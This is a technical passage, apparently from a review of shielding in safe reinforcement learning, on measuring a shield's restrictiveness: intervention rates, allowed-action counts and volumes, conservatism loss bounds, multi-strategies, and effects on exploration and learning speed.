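The unchanged share depends on both the shield and the agent. *Towards Responsible AI* defines a shield's interference set for a particular agent as the situations where the shield overrides that agent. For a pre-shield, these are the situations where the agent would have chosen a forbidden action if free to. In an extreme case described in the thesis, a shield is defined from an agent by allowing only what that agent does anyway, so it never interferes with that agent. The unchanged share is then 100%, even if the shield allows only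 one action in every state.

On the larger drone grid of Heck and colleagues, the same classical shield left between 16.0% and 98.7% of choices unchanged, depending on the agent.

In the earlier example of the fork and the cliff, the most permissive shield even leaves a smaller share of the agent's choices unchanged than the stricter shield does. It lets through only 1 of the agent's 101 choices, the turn towards the cliff. If the other branch is harmless, the stricter shield blocks only that turn and leaves the other 100 choices unchanged.

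The number of interventions is even harder to interpret for a trained agent, because the agent may have adapted to the shield. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), a quadrotor's safeguard intervened about 170 times on average, and the return was −177. When training included a small penalty for interventions, the average fell to about 1 and the return rose to −33. The penalty changed the agent's behaviour but not the safeguard's rules. With a penalty ten times as large, the average was about 51 interventions and the return was −114. A variant that treats the safeguard as part of the policy had the highest of these returns, −7.6, with about 6 interventions.

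Adapting to the shield can also make an agent worse at its task. In an experiment in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a penalty of 0.01 for each use of the shield did not change how often the agent triggered it. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent learned never to trigger the shield, and its performance fell drastically. The share of actions the shield leaves unchanged would be 100% for this agent, but only because the agent avoids every situation in which the shield might act.

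*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares several safeguards and training methods on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, and reports that lower intervention rates often coincided with higher rewards. All the safeguards use the same set of safe states, so the intervention rate probably reflects how well each agent has learned to stay within that set more than how much freedom the agent has.

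When the system changes, a shield can intervene more often without the controller performing worse. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) trained five controllers to steer a simulated vehicle around obstacles. They then varied the vehicle's mass, braking force and acceleration, and updated the shield to match. With a lower mass or stronger acceleration, the shield intervened more often, yet the vehicle earned similar or higher rewards and reached its goal about as often or more often. They found the median reward more informative than the intervention rate for detecting a controller that had got worse, and recommend combining several measures.

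### Blocking more and achieving more

A shield that allows a subset of the actions another allows in every state cannot have more allowed pairs, compliant policies or allowed paths, but it can still lead to better results with a given agent. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) applied shields to five agents that had to drive a robot to a target without a map. The first shield only prevented collisions, and the robot often moved back and forth in front of an obstacle until time ran out. The second also stopped the robot from repeating a recent action in nearly the same position. The third had the same rules as the second but replaced a forbidden action with the closest safe one.

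| Agent | Collision rules: success rate | Collision and loop rules: success rate | Closest safe action: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Moderate A | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Expert A without obstacle sensors | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.69 |

The additional rules improved the success rate for all five agents, although they only removed options. The largest gain came from the last change, which left the set of allowed actions unchanged. Counting allowed actions cannot measure that gain, because it depends entirely on the replacement actions.

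A shield can also block actions that a good agent does not need. *Safety through Permissibility* (2024) calls an action non-permissible if it cannot lead to the best expected return. Blocking such actions reduces the counts without reducing the best return. In the two-room example, a shield could block the move to the left and the three worthless actions on the right, leaving only one path, with an entropy of 0 and a return of 10.

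### Volumes for continuous actions

If an action is a force or a steering angle, σ(s) usually contains infinitely many actions. Its volume can then replace the count, and the share of allowed actions in a state becomes

vol(σ(s)) / vol(Act(s)).

For a one-dimensional action, volume means length. If a car can steer between −30 and 30 degrees and the shield allows −30 to 6, the allowed share is 36/60, or 60%.

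Volumes shrink quickly as the number of dimensions grows. A shield that halves the range of every control leaves 50% of the volume with one control and less than 2% with six. If two thrusters must always produce exactly equal force, the volume is zero, even though the agent can still choose any common force. The percentage also depends on the scale used for the action. Limiting speed to half its maximum leaves 50% of the range when the action is the speed, but only 25% when it is the kinetic energy, which grows with the square of the speed.

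The volume may also depend on how the software represents the safe set. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that maps the agent's full action range onto a box of safe actions. The box must have the same centre as the full range, so in the steering example the largest one runs from −6 to 6 degrees. This gives the agent 20% of the range, although 60% is safe.

That paper measures the agent's freedom under this method by dividing the average volume of the safe set during an episode by its volume at the equilibrium point, where the system is at rest in its target position. It plots this ratio alongside the intervention rates of the other safeguards. The two measures are hard to compare because a high intervention rate means that the safeguard often overrides the agent, while a high volume ratio, as the paper defines it, means that the agent has many safe actions.

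For continuous actions, an intervention rate counts a correction of a tenth of a degree as much as a full reversal. The average size of the correction would distinguish the two. For randomised policies, Anand and colleagues define a cost for each history from the difference between the original and shielded action probabilities, so a small shift counts less than a large one.

### Duplicate actions and unreachable states

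Like penalties, counts depend on how the engineer writes the model. Suppose the engineer adds six copies of one action in the left room. Shield A then allows 15 of 16 pairs instead of 9 of 10, and its number of allowed paths rises from 4 to 10. Shield B still allows 4 pairs, so its share falls from 40% to 25%. The copies don't change what the agent can achieve under either shield. Merging actions with identical effects removes this distortion but leaves near-duplicates, such as throttle settings of 50% and 51%.

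Counting unreachable states can hide real differences between shields. If the model contains another 90 pairs in states that no run can enter, and neither shield blocks any of them, A's share becomes 99% and B's 94%, so the gap between them shrinks from 50 percentage points to 5.

Software can produce many duplicate and unreachable states. Before Melcer and colleagues removed them, their gridworld shield had 71,130 states and their particle shield had 170,348. In a plain average over the original states, a situation that appeared 100 times would have counted 100 times as much as one that appeared once.

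### Where counts are still useful

Counts work best for comparing two versions of a shield on the same model, with the same actions and states. They are easy to compute, and a large drop after a change to the specification or the abstraction is a warning that something may have gone wrong. In the decentralised study, the count clearly separated a usable shield, with 22 joint actions per state, from a trivial one that allowed only one and would leave the agents nothing to learn.

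Counts and ratios are also useful when the designer cares about the number itself. If every intervention means hard braking or an alert to a human operator, the deployed agent's intervention rate directly measures how often this happens. To assess fault tolerance, the designer can count the reachable states that have only one allowed action.

Counts can also guide decisions while an algorithm constructs a shield, when training an agent for every option would take too long. The algorithm of Melcer and colleagues makes many arbitrary choices that do not affect safety but may affect performance. They suggest improving these choices by developing measures that need no training. The number of allowed joint actions is an obvious measure to try, but it will often leave ties that only information about the task can break, as with the two robots at the free cell.

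## How a shield changes the best achievable return

In the two-room example, the shield that scored better on every count reduced the best achievable return by nine tenths. Comparing the best achievable returns with and without a shield shows such losses directly.

Let J* be the highest return of any policy, J_safe the highest return of any policy that meets the safety requirement, and J_σ the highest return of any policy that can run under the shield σ. The total loss splits into two parts:

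J* − J_σ = (J* − J_safe) + (J_safe − J_σ).

The difference J* − J_safe is the return lost by requiring safety, which no safe shield can avoid. The difference J_safe − J_σ is the conservatism loss, which arises because the shield also blocks safe behaviour. If the conservatism loss is negative, the shield must be unsafe, because it allows a policy that earns more than any safe policy can.

Suppose a robot makes one delivery trip per step forever, with a discount factor of 0.9. A trip earns 12 through a pedestrian zone, 10 along the main road, and 9.5 along a back road. The specification forbids the pedestrian zone, and an overcautious shield also blocks the main road. The best return is 120 without restrictions, 100 under the specification, and 95 under the shield. The specification therefore lowers the best return by 20, and the shield's extra restriction lowers it by another 5, which is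 the conservatism loss.

A low return under a shield can be due to the specification rather than to an overly strict shield. In the two-state game of Wen and colleagues, strategies that meet the objective can get arbitrarily close to the best return of 100, but a multi-strategy that allows at most five extra steps limits the return to about 47. The loss of about 53 comes entirely from the multi-strategy, which is stricter than the specification requires. If the specification itself required the agent to leave after five extra steps, the specification would cause the whole loss.

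### Computing the two parts

In a known MDP with an absolute safety requirement, a designer can compute both parts by solving three models. The best return in the full MDP is J*. Deleting every action that could take the agent out of the winning region gives a smaller MDP whose best return is J_safe. Deleting from the full MDP every action that the shield blocks gives another whose best return is J_σ. If the shield has memory, the designer must first pair each state of the model with each setting of that memory.

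A pre-shield and a post-shield that allow the same actions have the same J_σ, as long as the post-shield's substitutes are themselves allowed. An optimal agent gains nothing from a good substitute because it could have proposed that action itself. Better substitutes can help a particular agent, as they did for the robots of Kim and colleagues, without changing the best achievable return.

When the probability of harm is bounded, deleting actions gives J_safe only if the model also tracks the remaining risk, as the safety levels of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do. Without this tracking, the best safe policy may need memory, because rewards are discounted over time while harm counts fully whenever it happens.

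### Inclusion and zero loss

If one shield allows every policy that another allows, its best return is at least as high for every reward function, because it is a maximum over a larger set. A shield can also have a higher best return without allowing everything that the other allows.

The conservatism loss is zero exactly when the shield allows some optimal safe policy, even if it blocks every other policy. If no safe policy attains J_safe, as in the two-state game, the shield must instead allow safe policies with returns arbitrarily close to J_safe.

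A designer who does not know the rewards would want zero loss for every possible reward function. For absolute safety, only the most permissive shield achieves this. If a shield blocks a safe action in a state the agent could safely reach, it has a positive loss under a reward function that rewards only taking that action in that state.

With a bound on the probability of harm, even a saturated shield can lose most of the return. Recall the saturated shields in the five-state example of Heck and colleagues, which limit the probability of the harmful action to p on the left and 1 − p on the right. Suppose the harmful action earns 8 on the left and 2 on the right, while the harmless actions earn nothing. The best return is then

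0.5 · 8p + 0.5 · 2(1 − p) = 1 + 3p.

The shield with p = 1 has no conservatism loss, and the shield with p = 0 loses 3 of the possible 4. Swapping the two rewards reverses the ranking, so a designer cannot choose the best p without knowing something about the rewards.

### A bound from the best action left

For absolute safety, the best allowed action in each state gives a bound on the conservatism loss. Let V*(s) be the highest return from state s when the agent uses only safe actions. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking the safe action a in s and then acting optimally with safe actions. For a memoryless shield that allows at least one action in every state, and only safe ones, define

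Δ = max over s of [V*(s) − max Q*(s, a) for a in σ(s)].

This is the most the agent can lose by having to take the best allowed action once instead of the best safe one.

Let π be the policy that always takes the allowed action with the highest Q*. Since Q*(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected value of rₜ + γV*(sₜ₊₁), the expected discounted sum of the gaps along a run of π is

E Σₜ γᵗ[V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)] = E Σₜ [γᵗV*(sₜ) − γᵗ⁺¹V*(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗrₜ].

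On the right, each value term cancels against the next, leaving V*(s₀) minus the return of π. This identity is the performance difference lemma. No gap exceeds Δ, so

J_safe − J_σ ≤ Δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Δ/(1 − γ).

In the delivery example, V* is 100 and the back road has a Q* of 9.5 + 0.9 · 100 = 99.5. So Δ is 0.5 and the bound is 5, which equals the conservatism loss. If the shield blocked the main road only on the first trip, the bound would still be 5, but the robot would lose only 0.5 in total. The bound is therefore loose when large gaps are rare.

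An agent that starts in the state with the largest gap loses at least Δ, because even optimal behaviour afterwards cannot make up for the loss from the first step. The loss from the worst starting state therefore lies between Δ and Δ/(1 − γ), which differ by a factor of 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

Penalties add up over the actions removed, while Δ depends only on the best action left. Suppose the robot has another 20 safe roads, all worse than the back road. A shield that allows only the main road blocks 21 safe actions but has Δ = 0, while one that blocks only the main road has Δ = 0.5. Adding copies of an action to the model does not change Δ, as long as the shield allows at least one of them.

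Δ has the disadvantage of requiring the rewards. A designer who can compute it exactly could also solve the shielded model and get the conservatism loss itself. The bound is most useful for comparing many candidate shields, because solving the safe model once gives Δ for all of them.

### Limiting the loss from the worst choice

When a person chooses among the allowed actions, the worst choice may matter more than the best. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, study systems that suggest several treatments and leave the decision to a doctor. Their non-deterministic policies are multi-strategies. A multi-strategy Π is ε-optimal if

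V^Π(s) ≥ (1 − ε)V*(s) for every state s,

where V^Π(s) is the return from s if the person always makes the worst allowed choice. With ε = 0.05, every way of following the suggestions earns at least 95% of the best return.

If the two permitted roads are the only actions in the delivery example, a multi-strategy that allows both is ε-optimal for ε = 0.05, because always taking the back road earns 95. Allowing only the back road is also ε-optimal but has a conservatism loss of 5, while allowing both roads has no loss. Allowing an additional action can never raise Δ, but it can lower V^Π.

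Milani Fard and Pineau give a simple test for including an action. Write r(s, a) for its expected immediate reward and s′ for the next state. The multi-strategy can safely include the action if

r(s, a) + γ(1 − ε) · E[V*(s′)] ≥ (1 − ε)V*(s).

Rearranging this shows that the gap V*(s) − Q*(s, a) may be at most ε/(1 − ε) times the immediate reward. For the back road, the limit is (0.05/0.95) · 9.5 = 0.5, which equals its gap.

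The multi-strategy that contains exactly the actions passing this test is unique, but it may be possible to allow more actions and remain ε-optimal. Adding them can require choosing between alternatives, because the union of two ε-optimal multi-strategies may not be ε-optimal. The paper's algorithms search for the ε-optimal multi-strategy with the most allowed actions in total. They take exponential time but can handle a few hundred state-action pairs. The paper also suggests maximising the sum, over all states, of the logarithm of the number of allowed actions, which spreads the choices more evenly over the states.

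In a web-navigation experiment, people who received hints from such a multi-strategy did better than both people without hints and the computer alone. Leaving a choice open can therefore help when the person has information that is missing from the model.

### Optimality under safety filtering

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, give a condition for zero conservatism loss that does not mention rewards. Their safety filter is a post-shield φ that turns a proposed action a into an executed action φ(s, a). Let Ω* be the winning region, and let A_safe(s) be the actions in s that are certain to keep the agent there. The filter is "perfect" if, for every state s in Ω*:

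- φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s) for every action a.
- φ(s, a) = a for every a in A_safe(s).

The filter must therefore replace every unsafe action with a safe one and leave safe actions unchanged. Such a filter is the post-shield version of the most permissive shield for absolute safety.

The proof compares two equations for the best return. In the filtered environment, it satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[V(s′)]].

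For each state s, φ maps the full set of actions onto A_safe(s), so the equation is the same as the one for the best safe policy. Discounting ensures that it has only one bounded solution. A policy within ε of the optimum in the filtered environment is therefore within ε of the best safe policy, provided the same filter stays in place after training.

The theorem assumes that every episode starts in Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. It also shows that an algorithm guaranteed to converge in ordinary discounted MDPs converges with the filter in place, provided the algorithm's own conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold.

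Oh and colleagues conclude that safety filtering need not reduce performance. Their theorem compares the agent only with other safe policies, so it shows that the conservatism loss is zero, but the safety requirement itself can still lower the best achievable return. They say the filter must be "sufficiently permissive", although the theorem covers only perfect filters. A filter that blocks some safe actions has a conservatism loss of at most Δ/(1 − γ), and the loss is zero if the filter still allows an optimal safe policy.

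In a finite model, a designer can check the condition before learning, because finding Ω* requires only the possible transitions. In large continuous systems, this is usually impossible. The experiments used a simulated car whose observations consist of 40 or 72 numbers, while the standard exact method does not scale beyond about six continuous dimensions. Oh and colleagues therefore used two approximate filters:

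- The value-based filter uses a neural network to estimate whether the car is still safe.
- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy. It accepts the action only if the car can come to a stop safely.

The rollout-based filter had no safety violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, but it may be stricter than necessary. It rejects a safe action whenever its fallback policy fails to stop the car in time, even if another policy could.

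With either filter, the agent's final return matched or exceeded those of an unfiltered agent and of a standard constrained-learning method. This suggests that the conservatism loss was small but does not prove it was zero, since the other agents may not have reached their best returns. On one task, the agent with the rollout-based filter clearly beat the unfiltered agent. The unfiltered agent could have taken the same actions, so it had not found its optimum on that task.

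For the value-based filter, the researchers tried several safety thresholds and kept the one with the highest return and the fewest violations. They therefore chose the filter's permissiveness after seeing the training results.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) warns that rejecting unsafe actions can prevent an agent from learning an optimal policy, even with perfect safety information. This can happen even though a perfect filter keeps an optimal safe policy available, because a practical learning algorithm may fail to find that policy.

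### Loss under a bound on the probability of harm

The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can have zero conservatism loss when safety is a bound on the probability of harm, because the agent declares its own safety levels. If the shield is given the exact lowest achievable probability of harm from each state, the best policy under it achieves the same return as the best safe policy, even if that policy uses memory.

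In practice, an algorithm slightly overestimates the risk, because underestimates could make the shield unsafe. The conservatism loss approaches zero as the estimates improve, provided some policy has a risk strictly below the bound.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* turns this into a numerical guarantee. Let p be the allowed probability of harm, β₀ the estimated lowest risk from the initial state, and e the largest error in the estimates. If β₀ is below p and every reward lies between −Z and Z, the conservatism loss is at most

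2Zε/(1 − γ), where ε = e/(e + p − β₀).

ε can be understood as the probability of switching to the safest policy. The estimation error may make the best safe policy appear to have a risk of p + e, which is too high. If the agent follows the safest policy with probability ε and the best safe policy otherwise, its apparent risk is (1 − ε)(p + e) + εβ₀ = p.

Suppose p = 0.1, β₀ = 0.05, e = 0.001, Z = 1 and γ = 0.9. Then ε is about 0.02 and the loss is at most 0.39, where returns range from −10 to 10. If β₀ is 0.099 instead, ε rises to 0.5 and the bound on the loss rises to 10. The same estimation error therefore matters far more when even the safest policy nearly reaches the allowed risk.

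A designer can calculate this bound before learning, since it requires the range of the rewards but not the rewards themselves. If the shield uses an abstraction, the theorem also requires the abstract history to determine the actual one. Otherwise, the best safe policy might depend on details that the abstraction omits.

When the transition probabilities are estimated from samples, the guarantee also depends on how far the learned model is from the true one. For undiscounted returns, it also depends on how long a run can take to reach either harm or permanent safety. The paper's general upper bound on this time is n/qⁿ steps, where n is the number of states in the safety model and q is a minimum-probability parameter. With n = 10 and q = 0.1, the bound is 10¹¹ steps, which makes the guarantee very weak.

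In the experiments, however, the returns approached those of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities as the number of samples per state-action pair grew towards 20,000. With too few samples, the method could not construct a shield for a slippery version of Pac-Man. The conservatism loss here comes from not knowing the environment well enough, so more data can reduce it.

### Risk budgets with a learned cost estimate

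*ProSh* does not require a model of the environment. It limits the expected discounted cost to a threshold d and learns an estimate Q_b(s, a) of the lowest expected cost after taking action a in state s. The shield adds to the state a risk budget x, roughly the expected cost the agent may still incur.

At each step, the agent proposes a probability π(a) and a budget y(a) for every action. While x is large enough to cover the safest action, the shield requires that

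y(a) ≥ Q_b(s, a) for every action, and γ_c · Σ π(a) · y(a) ≤ x,

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. The shield raises any budget that is too low. If the average is then too high, it shifts just enough probability to the action with the lowest estimated cost. For example, suppose the budget is 0.5, a risky action costs 1 and a safe one costs nothing. Without discounting, an agent that proposes the risky action with probability 0.8 may take it with probability 0.5. A classical shield would block the risky action completely, even if the best policy within the budget sometimes takes it.

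Let e now be the largest error in Q_b. According to the proof in the paper's appendix, an agent that starts with a sufficient budget x₀ has an expected cost of at most

x₀/γ_c + 2e/(1 − γ_c).

(The theorem in the main text has x₀ in place of x₀/γ_c.) The experiments used γ_c = 0.995, so an error of 0.01 adds 4 to the guaranteed limit. With cost thresholds of 5 and 10, useful guarantees require very accurate estimates. A designer cannot check this accuracy before learning because the true lowest costs are unknown.

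The optimality theorem covers only deterministic environments. It guarantees that some shielded policy earns at least as much as the best policy with cost at most d, provided the agent starts with a budget of up to γ_c · d + 2γ_c · e/(1 − γ_c). With this larger starting budget, the guaranteed limit on the cost rises to d + 4e/(1 − γ_c). Unless the cost estimate is exact, the theorems cannot guarantee both the optimal return and a cost of at most d.

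The restriction to deterministic environments matters because the agent chooses one budget per action, not one per possible next state. After action a leads to state s′, the new budget is y(a) plus the difference between the estimated lowest costs before and after the transition. Every possible next state therefore gets the same allowance above its estimated lowest cost.

In the five-state example, let each harmful action cost 1, with d = 0.5 and the rewards of 8 and 2 from before. Without discounting, *ProSh* gives the agent a budget of 0.5 in both the left and the right state, so it can take each harmful action with probability at most 0.5. The best return under *ProSh* is 2.5, although the agent could get 4 by using the whole budget on the left. This conservatism loss of 1.5 remains even with perfect cost estimates. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids this loss, but it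 requires a model of the safety-relevant transitions.

In one of the paper's navigation tasks, *ProSh* achieved a lower return than two algorithms that exceeded the cost limit. Part of that difference may be return that any policy must give up to stay within the limit, so the result does not show how much was lost to conservatism.

### Changing the multi-strategy when the return is too low

A designer can also start with an imperfect multi-strategy and replace it if the agent does poorly. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) does this for a robot that must minimise its expected cost while keeping the probability of harm below a bound. The robot knows the transition probabilities but not the costs of its actions.

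A single memoryless multi-strategy may not be enough because individually safe actions can be unsafe in combination, as in the three-state example. Listing all these conflicts is impractical because their number can grow exponentially. In one family of models, 40 decision states produce at least a million minimal conflicts.

Junges and colleagues therefore repeat four steps:

1. A solver finds a safe multi-strategy, excluding the strategies that earlier rounds have already selected.
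2. The robot explores within it by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and finds the compliant strategy with the lowest cost.
3. The program computes the lowest cost that any strategy could have, safe or not. It uses the costs learned so far and known lower limits for the rest.
4. The procedure stops if the robot's cost is acceptable or equals this lower bound. Otherwise, it starts again with a new multi-strategy.

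The procedure eventually finds the best safe strategy of the kind it searches, because in the worst case it tries them all. The implementation searches only deterministic memoryless strategies, so it might miss a randomised strategy with a lower cost.

The table shows results for a robot avoiding a janitor, a machine following a line, and an explorer that has to stay in contact with its controller.

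| Model | Lowest safe cost | Round | Lowest cost found | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janitor, 625 states | 88.6 | 1 | 88.6 | 84 |
| Line, 455 states | 716.0 | 1 | 717.1 | 715.4 |
| Line, 455 states | 716.0 | 13 | 716.5 | 715.9 |
| Explorer, 823 states | 54.5 | 1 | 113.3 | 0.3 |
| Explorer, 823 states | 54.5 | 3 | 57.3 | 0.3 |
| Explorer, 1,495 states | 72.9 | 1 | 163.1 | 0.42 |
| Explorer, 1,495 states | 72.9 | 7 | 78.2 | 0.42 |

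For costs, the conservatism loss is the lowest cost found minus the lowest safe cost. It was zero for the janitor model after one round, but 58.8 for the smaller explorer model. The program tries to add as many actions as possible to each multi-strategy, so even one with little or no room for more can exclude every good strategy.

The program also cannot detect when the conservatism loss has reached zero, because its lower bound includes unsafe strategies. In the janitor model, the robot found the best safe strategy in the first round, but the bound of 84 did not rule out a better one. In the smaller explorer model, the bound stayed at 0.3 because an explorer that never communicates uses hardly any energy. After three rounds, the remaining gap was 57, of which only 2.8 was conservatism loss. Junges and colleagues suggest computing a tighter bound that takes the safety requirement into account.

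## How a shield changes exploration and learning speed

A shield with no conservatism loss keeps the best safe policy available, but the learner may still take longer to find it. A shield usually slows learning if it cuts off states or lengthens the route to the reward, but removing useless or fatal actions usually speeds learning up because the learner wastes fewer episodes.

Suppose an agent can reach a reward of 1 along a ledge or through a wood. The ledge takes ten steps, and at each step the agent can walk on or step off, which ends the episode. The wood has twelve forks, and a wrong turn at any of them leads to a harmless dead end that also ends the episode. One shield only blocks stepping off, and a stricter one closes the whole ledge. For a discount factor of 0.99 and an agent that chooses uniformly at random, the results are:

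| | Best return | Chance of reaching the reward in an episode | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.904 | 0.06% | 1,638 episodes |
| Stepping off blocked | 0.904 | 50% | 2 episodes |
| Ledge closed | 0.886 | 0.02% | 4,096 episodes |

The two shields' best returns differ by only 2%, but their expected waits differ by a factor of about 2,000. Blocking the fatal step makes the reward about 800 times as easy to find without changing the best return.

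### Measures of exploration

The simplest measure is the set of states the agent can reach under the shield. Computing it requires only the shield and the graph of possible transitions, not probabilities or rewards. This set shows which regions the shield cuts off, but not how likely the agent is to enter the rest. In the example, the agent can reach the end of the ledge whether or not a shield blocks it from stepping off.

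The chance p that an episode reaches the reward measures this difference. If the agent explores in the same way until its first success, the expected wait is 1/p episodes, and the chance of at least one success in n episodes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01, the expected wait is 100 episodes, but the agent has a 37% chance of not reaching the reward in the first 100. Calculating p requires the transition probabilities, the exploration policy and the location of the reward. If the transition probabilities are unknown, a designer can estimate p by sampling from a simulator, unless p is too small. This measure covers only the first success, which the agent still has to learn to repeat.

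State coverage is the share of states that the agent has visited after n episodes. If a fixed exploration policy visits state s in an episode with probability pₛ, the expected coverage is the average of 1 − (1 − pₛ)ⁿ over all states. A learner changes its policy during training, so its coverage usually has to be measured from a training log. Measuring coverage does not require the rewards, but it weights useless and valuable states equally. To compare shields, a designer should use the same set of states as the denominator each time, such as all states that a safe agent could reach. Using only the states reachable under each shield would hide the regions that a strict shield cuts off.

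Regret is the total return lost during learning. Let Jₖ be the expected return of the policy that the agent follows in episode k. Over K episodes, the regret compared with the best safe policy is

Σ (J_safe − Jₖ) = K · (J_safe − J_σ) + Σ (J_σ − Jₖ).

The first term is the conservatism loss, which recurs in every episode. The second is the loss from not yet having found the best policy under the shield. Suppose a strict shield has a conservatism loss of 1 and its learner finds the best allowed policy immediately, while a looser shield has no conservatism loss but its learner loses a total of 500 before finding the best policy. The strict shield has the lower regret for the first 500 episodes, and the looser one does after that. Regret is mainly useful in benchmarks where researchers know the best achievable returns, which are needed to calculate it.

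### Shields that depend on what the agent has explored

Exploration matters even more when the shield itself is learned from the agent's experience. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues assume the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. Their algorithm estimates the probabilities during training and computes a new shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose probability of staying safe is within 0.01 of the highest. The researchers trained Q-learning agents in five environments and repeated each configuration 100 times.

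In one environment, an ant has to walk around a predator to reach a goal, and it may slip towards the predator. Heat maps from single training runs show that the agent explored widely around its route when it had no shield or a shield that used the true probabilities. With shields based on intervals for the unknown probabilities, the agent also found the goal, but only along a few narrow paths. With a shield based on single estimates of those probabilities, the agent hardly left the area around the start.

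A shield blocks an action when it has too little data about it, and the agent then can't collect the data that could show the action to be safe. To break this cycle, the algorithm ignores the shield on 5% of steps, or about five steps in a 100-step episode, and picks from all actions at random. When the researchers limited these random choices to actions the shield allowed, the agent failed to find better routes in the ant environment and in one where it collects rewards near a gravity well. In some other environments, the limit made no significant difference because the first route the agent found was already good enough.

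The cycle can also make a cautious shield less safe. In an aircraft environment, the agent repeatedly visited the states along its first profitable route, so the estimates there became more precise and the route looked safer than the alternatives. The shield then kept the agent on that route, although a safer one may have existed.

The first shield update, after 1,000 episodes, lowered the reward in three of the environments. Before the update, almost every action seemed unsafe, so the shield allowed only those close to the safest. The new shield allowed a very different set of actions, and the agent had to adapt as if its environment had changed. Its reward recovered over time, so a measurement taken just after an update would make the new shield look worse than it is.

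Updating the shield more often had no consistent effect. With updates every 500 episodes instead of every 1,000, the final reward rose from 57 to 85 in an environment with sinkholes, but fell from 5.3 to −10.5 in the ant environment and from 8.3 to 3.0 near the gravity well.

The researchers also varied how many steps the shield looks ahead. A longer lookahead generally makes the shield stricter, because more possible accidents count against an action. The table gives the reward of the final policy, with the probability of an unsafe episode in brackets.

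| Environment | 6-step lookahead | 25-step lookahead | 100-step lookahead | 200-step lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.42 (3.1%) | 5.71 (4.2%) | 5.27 (4.4%) | 5.33 (3.1%) |
| Sinkholes | 48.50 (3.3%) | 56.31 (3.7%) | 57.05 (3.7%) | 57.18 (3.6%) |
| Crossroads | 9.57 (40.1%) | 9.57 (40.1%) | 5.12 (0.0%) | 5.12 (0.0%) |
| Gravity well | 24.61 (47.1%) | 22.16 (21.5%) | 8.27 (4.0%) | 1.24 (1.5%) |

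A longer lookahead lowered the agent's reward near the gravity well but raised it among the sinkholes. At the crossroads, where the agent chooses between a safe road and a riskier, more rewarding one, it switched to the safe road once the lookahead reached 100 steps.

Part of the reward loss near the gravity well occurs because the shield has not yet learned the true probabilities. When the shield was given those probabilities, the agent earned 19.86 and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe. The adaptive shield with a 100-step lookahead led to nearly the same risk but less than half the reward.

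### Fixed shields of different strictness

A shield's effect on learning speed is easier to see when the shield stays the same throughout training. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer trained agents on the slippery cliff with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and without a shield, five times each. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for slipping into lava. With either threshold, it earned high rewards early in training and rarely slipped into the lava. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping. Having a shield therefore seems to have mattered more than its exact strictness.

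In their second environment, an adversary tries to catch the agent, and the shield allows no risk. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary effectively, and its reward stayed low. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* has a similar demonstration with two drones, in which the unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward, but the shielded agent needed only a fraction of the training time.

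The review's windy drone demonstration also suggests that a moderate amount of freedom can be best for learning. Könighofer and colleagues found that the drone learned faster and collected more reward with either of the two looser shields than with the strictest shield, whose threshold was zero, or with no shield. As in the ledge example, the strictest shield blocked the shorter route.

A shield can also speed up learning by enforcing a rule the agent would otherwise have to discover. In the mine-pump experiment of Georgescu and colleagues, agents learned much faster behind the three shields that always switched the pump on at high water. A fourth shield did not strictly enforce this rule, and the agent behind it learned as slowly as an agent without a shield. Learning speed depended on whether the shield enforced this rule, which a count of allowed actions would not show.

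The benefit also depends on the task. Oh and colleagues used the same two kinds of safety filter on two driving tasks and found that learning sped up less on one than on the other.

Removing bad actions can help even when the agent does not explore. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents that learn from a fixed dataset. With a shield, these agents reached the same performance with less data and generally converged faster. With enough data, the methods tended to reach similar results with and without a shield, but in a benchmark of random MDPs the shielded methods kept their advantage even with larger datasets.

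Restrictions can speed up learning even when their purpose isn't safety. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, restricted agents to actions close to those suggested by a human rule of thumb. When actions can be ranked, as order quantities can, a mask can allow every action within a distance M of the suggested one. With M = 0, the agent can only copy the rule, and a larger M gives the agent more freedom to improve on it. In a task where the agent could switch off electrical loads only a limited number of times, an agent without a mask never learned to manage the load. Overly restrictive masks led to worse results because they kept the agent from finding better actions than the rule of thumb.

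### Rare rewards and limited observations

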